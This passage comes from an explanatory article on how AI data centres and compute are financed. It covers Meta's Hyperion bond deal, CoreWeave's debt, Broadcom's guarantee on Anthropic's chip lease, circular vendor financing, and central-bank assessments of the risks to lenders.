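| 90% debt | All of their $0.8 billion | $1.2 billion | Nothing |
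| 90% debt, with a tenant that guarantees the full cost | Nothing | Nothing | $2.0 billion |

The last row holds only if the tenant can pay. Lenders often supply 70% to 80% of the cost of a data centre's buildings and power, according to Van Nieuwerburgh. For Hyperion they supplied about 90%, because Meta backs the debt.

### How the Hyperion deal works

Meta began building Hyperion, a campus that will draw about 2 gigawatts, in December 2024. In October 2025, funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital took an 80% stake in a joint venture that owns the campus, and Meta kept 20%. The venture's $27 billion budget (Meta, 2025) pays for buildings, power, cooling and network connections, but not chips. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that IT equipment costs $28 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, filling the campus would cost more than $55 billion, so the deal covers only about a third of the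 total investment.

The venture, called Beignet, raised $27.3 billion by selling bonds that pay 6.58% a year and mature in 2049. *Data Centers* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) puts the price of Blue Owl's stake at $2.5 billion, while Meta said Blue Owl's funds contributed about $7 billion in cash. The two figures probably measure different things. Beignet's assets were worth about $30.4 billion, which left $3.1 billion for the owners to supply, and Blue Owl's 80% share of that is $2.5 billion. The rest of the $7 billion may have come from the bonds, since Meta said that debt would fund part of Blue Owl's capital. Meta got back about $3 billion for the land and unfinished buildings it had contributed.

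Meta will run the campus and rent all of it from 2029, under up to five consecutive four-year leases. The rent pays the bondholders. Such leases usually last at least ten years, according to Bisnow, but bondholders accepted shorter ones because Meta also guaranteed a minimum value for the campus if Meta leaves.

Meta bears most of the construction risk as well. According to findvalue23's *Study*, it owes rent from June 2029 even if the buildings are late, though it later gets credits for this, and it covers any costs above 105% of the budget.

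### Renewal, a good exit and a bad one

At the end of each lease, Meta can renew or give up part or all of the campus. If it leaves, the venture sells what Meta has given up, and Meta owes

payment = max(0, guaranteed minimum − sale price)

The next table applies this formula to 2033, when the first lease ends. If the venture repays its bonds in equal yearly amounts over the 20 years of leases, it pays about $2.5 billion a year and still owes about $24 billion in 2033. The example assumes that the guaranteed minimum equals this debt. The sale prices are invented.

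| What happens in 2033 | Meta pays | Bondholders | Owners of the venture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta renews | Rent for four more years | Receive their payments from the rent | Keep the campus |
| Meta leaves, and the campus sells for $28 billion | Nothing | Get $24 billion | Share $4 billion: $3.2 billion for Blue Owl's funds, $0.8 billion for Meta |
| Meta leaves, and the campus sells for $10 billion | $14 billion | Get $24 billion | Get nothing |

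If Meta earns too little from the campus, its shareholders bear the loss through the rent if it renews, or through the guarantee if it leaves and the campus's price is low. The $14 billion guarantee payment equals more than five years of rent at $2.5 billion a year, so the right to leave is worth most when other companies want the campus. But Meta is more likely to want to leave when demand for AI is weak, and few other companies would want the campus then.

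Meta said its guarantee is capped and covers only the first 16 years. On the same repayment schedule, the venture would still owe about $8.5 billion when the guarantee ends. Van Nieuwerburgh concludes that the guaranteed amounts are high enough to repay the bonds. They may be higher still, because The Wall Street Journal's *Three AI Megadeals Are Breaking New Ground on Wall Street* reports that Blue Owl's stake also has a debt-like guarantee from Meta. In that case, Meta would pay more than $14 billion after a bad exit, and Blue Owl's funds would get something back.

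Bondholders therefore depend mainly on Meta's ability to pay, and hardly at all on what this campus earns. Meta had $90 billion of cash and securities and $84 billion of long-term debt at the end of June 2026, according to Meta (2026). Investors seem to have thought the bonds paid well for the risk. Their price rose about 10% soon after the sale, and the bond manager PIMCO, which had bought nearly $18 billion of them, made a profit of about $2 billion.

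Meta could have borrowed in its own name at an interest rate about 1.2 percentage points lower. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the difference adds $5.7 billion of interest over the bonds' life, which Meta pays through its rent. In return, Meta keeps most of the obligation off its balance sheet. Under American accounting rules, it can leave out the later leases because it isn't likely enough to renew them, and the guarantee because it isn't likely enough to have to pay it. But if Meta doesn't renew, the guarantee applies, so one of the two obligations is certain to take effect.

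### CoreWeave and its lenders

A neocloud has no rich parent company to guarantee its debts, so it first signs a customer to a take-or-pay contract, under which the customer pays for every hour, used or not. The neocloud then borrows against the contract and the GPUs, buys the equipment, and repays the lenders from the customer's payments.

CoreWeave's latest accounts show how much of the income goes to lenders. The table's 2026 figures come from Dina (2026), *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*, and the earlier figures come from CoreWeave (2025).

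| | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1,365 million | $3,660 million |
| Operating income | $52 million | $207 million |
| Interest | $311 million | $846 million |
| Net loss | $110 million | $709 million |
| Operating income as a share of interest | 17% | 24% |

CoreWeave's interest expense was 23% of its revenue, and its operating income covered only a quarter of that interest. The shortfall is partly due to timing, because CoreWeave plans to spend $37 billion to $39 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, nearly three times its expected revenue, and has to pay interest on much of that before the new sites earn anything. Operating income also understates the cash available for interest, because the company subtracts depreciation first. But CoreWeave assumes that its servers last six years when it calculates depreciation, and a shorter life would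 reduce operating income.

At the end of September, CoreWeave's customers had signed contracts for another $132.5 billion of computing, about nine years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. CoreWeave's debt was $46.9 billion. The contracts would comfortably cover the debt if customers paid in full and CoreWeave could supply the computing for much less than they pay.

Customers in financial trouble may not pay in full, and this is most dangerous when a few of them account for most of the revenue. If a struggling customer that provided 40% of CoreWeave's revenue negotiated a 25% price cut, revenue would fall 10%, or $366 million a quarter, which is more than CoreWeave's operating income in the third quarter. OpenAI, which has a long-term deal with CoreWeave, is still making heavy losses.

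Investors already treat lending to CoreWeave as riskier than lending against its customers' contracts. Some of its bonds recently yielded more than 16%, and its shares had lost more than 40% of their value in a month (Wheatley, 2026, *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*). Yet the company is planning a loan backed by customer contracts at only 7% to 7.5%. The lenders would have first claim on particular customers' payments. Holders of the ordinary bonds get only what is left, so each new secured loan can leave these bondholders worse off.

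CoreWeave's finance chief said in November that the parent company would not issue more unsecured debt through 2027 at current yields. It expects customers to pay about $9 billion in advance over three months instead. These prepayments shift some risk to customers, who could lose money if CoreWeave failed before it delivered the computing. According to Fortune (2026), CoreWeave's chief executive said in August that even older chips were renting at prices last seen years ago. CoreWeave could therefore probably replace a customer that left today, and the bigger risk is that customers leave after rents have fallen.

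### When the contract ends before the loan

A lender is safest if the borrower repays the loan before the customer's contract ends and before the chips stop generating income. Few AI deals meet both conditions.

| Arrangement | Customer's commitment | Debt | Asset's useful life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperion | 4 years at a time, from 2029 | To 2049 | 20 years or more |
| Anthropic's lease of Google's chips | 5 years | Repaid from the lease | About 5 years |
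| Lake Mariner, a data centre for Anthropic | 10 years, with options for 10 more | Repaid from the rent | 20 years or more |
| Private loans to AI companies | Varies | 4.7 years on average | Varies |

The details of the two Anthropic deals come from Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Aldasoro and colleagues found that private lenders give AI companies almost the same terms as other borrowers, with loans lasting 4.7 years on average for AI companies and 4.8 for the others. Many of the loans to AI companies don't pay for chips, but for those that do, 4.7 years is most of the time that the chips used as collateral can be expected to earn income.

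The IT equipment for one of the campus's GPUs costs $66,500. If a neocloud borrows 75% of that at 8% and repays it in equal instalments over five years, its loan payments come to $1.43 per GPU-hour. Electricity, other running costs and the building add 80 cents, so the GPU must earn $2.23 an hour to cover everything. If a customer signs a three-year contract at $4.50 an hour, the neocloud still owes about $22,300 on the GPU when the contract ends. If market rents have fallen by 30% a year, the GPU then rents for $1.54 an hour, which leaves only 74 cents towards the $1.43 loan payment.

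The lender could avoid this loss by insisting on faster repayment. In the first three years, the GPU earns almost $60,000 more than the neocloud needs to keep up with its payments, enough to clear the remaining debt more than twice over. But a growing neocloud would rather spend that money on more GPUs, so a three-year contract protects the lender only if the loan agreement stops it from doing that.

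The largest companies have less trouble with short loans. PREA Quarterly (2026), a property investors' magazine, reports that long-dated bond sales like Hyperion's have postponed a wave of refinancing that had worried one analyst. Debt is still mismatched with short-lived GPUs elsewhere in the industry.

### When a supplier pays for its own sales

Anthropic's chip lease puts some of the risk on a supplier. Investors led by Apollo agreed to lend up to $34.5 billion to a company set up solely to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's chips, known as TPUs, and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which makes the chips with Google, promised to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported $29 billion. The largest part of this protected debt pays 5.75%. The remaining $4.5 billion of debt is unprotected, ranks behind the rest for repayment and pays 8.5%.

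Suppose Anthropic stopped paying while the whole $34.5 billion was outstanding. In practice, the debt would be smaller, because lenders release the money in stages and Anthropic's payments reduce it. If the chips sold for $33 billion, the protected lenders would be repaid in full, the unprotected lenders would lose $1.5 billion, and Broadcom would pay nothing. If the chips sold for $15 billion, Broadcom would pay the other $15 billion owed to the protected lenders, and the unprotected lenders would lose everything. Broadcom could also take over the lease, but it would then need another use for the chips.

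Google has made similar promises for data centres that Fluidstack is renting on Anthropic's behalf. Five projects have borrowed about $15.2 billion, and Google will cover part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying. In return for its promise at Lake Mariner, Google received rights to buy shares in the developer, TeraWulf.

A supplier's guarantee is weakest when lenders need it most. Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?* points out that Broadcom's own credit depends on selling AI chips, and compares its guarantee to those that bond insurers gave before the 2008 financial crisis. If several AI developers stopped paying at once, Broadcom would lose sales and owe money on its guarantees, and the market would be full of used chips.

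Deals in which a supplier funds its own customer are often called circular. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends it all on chips that cost $3 billion to make. In the first year, the chip maker reports $10 billion of sales and a $7 billion profit, whether or not the developer later succeeds. If the developer fails, the chip maker writes off its $10 billion stake, for an overall loss of the $3 billion it spent making the chips. If the developer finds enough paying users, the stake keeps its value and the deal pays off.

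Suppliers in many industries finance their customers' purchases, which doesn't by itself mean that demand is weak. Carmakers, for example, lend to buyers so that they can get a car sooner and repay the loan from income they earn elsewhere. A circular deal hides weak demand when the customer lacks that outside income and can keep buying only while the supplier keeps providing the money.

By this test, Anthropic's lease looks mostly like ordinary vendor finance. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that use its models, and outside investors lent $4.5 billion without Broadcom's protection. But that loan is only 13% of the debt, and it cost 2.75 percentage points more than the largest protected part. OpenAI's orders are weaker evidence of demand, because its revenue doesn't cover its costs and some of the money it spends comes from its suppliers.

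In September 2025, Nvidia agreed to buy up to $6.3 billion of CoreWeave's unsold capacity through early 2032. While demand is strong, the agreement costs Nvidia little and helps CoreWeave borrow to buy Nvidia's chips. If demand weakened, Nvidia would start renting back chips it had sold, and CoreWeave's revenue would fall less than demand from its other customers. Investors could see that difference only if CoreWeave reported Nvidia's payments separately.

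### The shift to outside money

The largest companies are also turning to outside money, because capital spending is using up the cash from their operations. Meta's operations brought in $31.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026, but capital spending left only $0.8 billion of that. Alphabet's free cash flow was negative in the third quarter.

They have made up the difference by borrowing and selling shares. The five largest American spenders issued about $120 billion of bonds in 2025, compared with an average of $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024, and passed the 2025 figure in the first half of 2026, according to Chicago Booth. Alphabet sought $84 billion from shareholders, ARPU (2026) reported. Oracle announced plans to raise $50 billion from shares and bonds after banks had trouble finding lenders for $38 billion of debt on one of its campuses, according to Powerloom's *The First Fissures*.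 New shares are the safest option for the company because it never has to repay the money, and any loss falls on the buyers.

Leases add obligations that don't appear as debt. The credit rating agency Moody's counted about $970 billion of lease commitments at the hyperscalers in early 2026, of which $660 billion was not on their balance sheets. Another agency, S&P, later counted $675 billion of signed leases that had not yet begun. The two totals overlap, so adding them would count some leases twice.

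A lease protects the landlord only until it ends. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that if a hyperscaler needs less computing, it may move work out of rented buildings and into its own. If a company owns 6 gigawatts and rents 4, and its needs fall by 20%, it can give up half of its rented space as leases expire and keep all of its own sites busy. A modest fall in demand would then cause large losses for landlords and their lenders.

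### How far could the losses spread?

In January 2026, Aldasoro and colleagues, writing for the BIS, judged that the risks to financial stability "appear moderate". Data centres and chip factories accounted for about 1% of American GDP, similar to the shale oil boom of the 2010s. Private lenders had more than $200 billion of loans to AI-related companies, but these made up only about 5% of the average fund's lending. The judgement depended on AI companies meeting investors' high expectations for their earnings.

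Aldasoro and colleagues also noticed that lenders charged AI companies about the same interest as other borrowers, while share prices implied exceptional profits. They concluded that lenders might be underestimating the risk or shareholders overestimating the profits. Both prices could be right, because lenders don't share in exceptional profits and care only about the risk of not being repaid. But if AI companies are more likely to default than other borrowers, lenders are charging them too little.

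By June the BIS sounded more worried. In its annual report, it warned that disappointing returns could cause lenders to pull back suddenly and lead to "a protracted investment bust", according to *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report* (Lichtenberg, 2026). It criticised circular deals for their poorly disclosed terms and saw a risk that borrowers had pledged the same asset to more than one lender. Two lenders who each think they can seize the same $1 billion of GPUs would then have to share them. The BIS also put AI and IT companies at about 15% of direct lending funds' portfolios. This group is much broader than the one in the January figure, so the two figures don't show that exposure had tripled. But the five largest spenders were on course to double their investment in a year, so the January judgement was about a smaller boom.

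In Chicago Booth's rough stress test of a severe downturn, AI-related shares lose $10 trillion to $14 trillion in value. Lenders lose $60 billion to $140 billion, or 6% to 13% of the roughly $1.1 trillion of debt identified in the article. Private credit funds would lose first, with pension plans, university endowments and some insurers behind them. Banks mostly hold safer claims, so Chicago Booth doesn't expect a repeat of the 2008 financial crisis.

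The article argues that the lenders' losses could emerge slowly, because many private funds don't rely on short-term borrowing and rarely sell their loans. Zhang Tao, the BIS's representative for Asia and the Pacific, thinks a correction could unfold much faster than past banking crises. How fast losses emerge depends partly on whether the funds' investors can withdraw their money. Most private credit funds lock it in for years, but some that are open to the general public have already had to sell assets to repay investors who wanted to leave.
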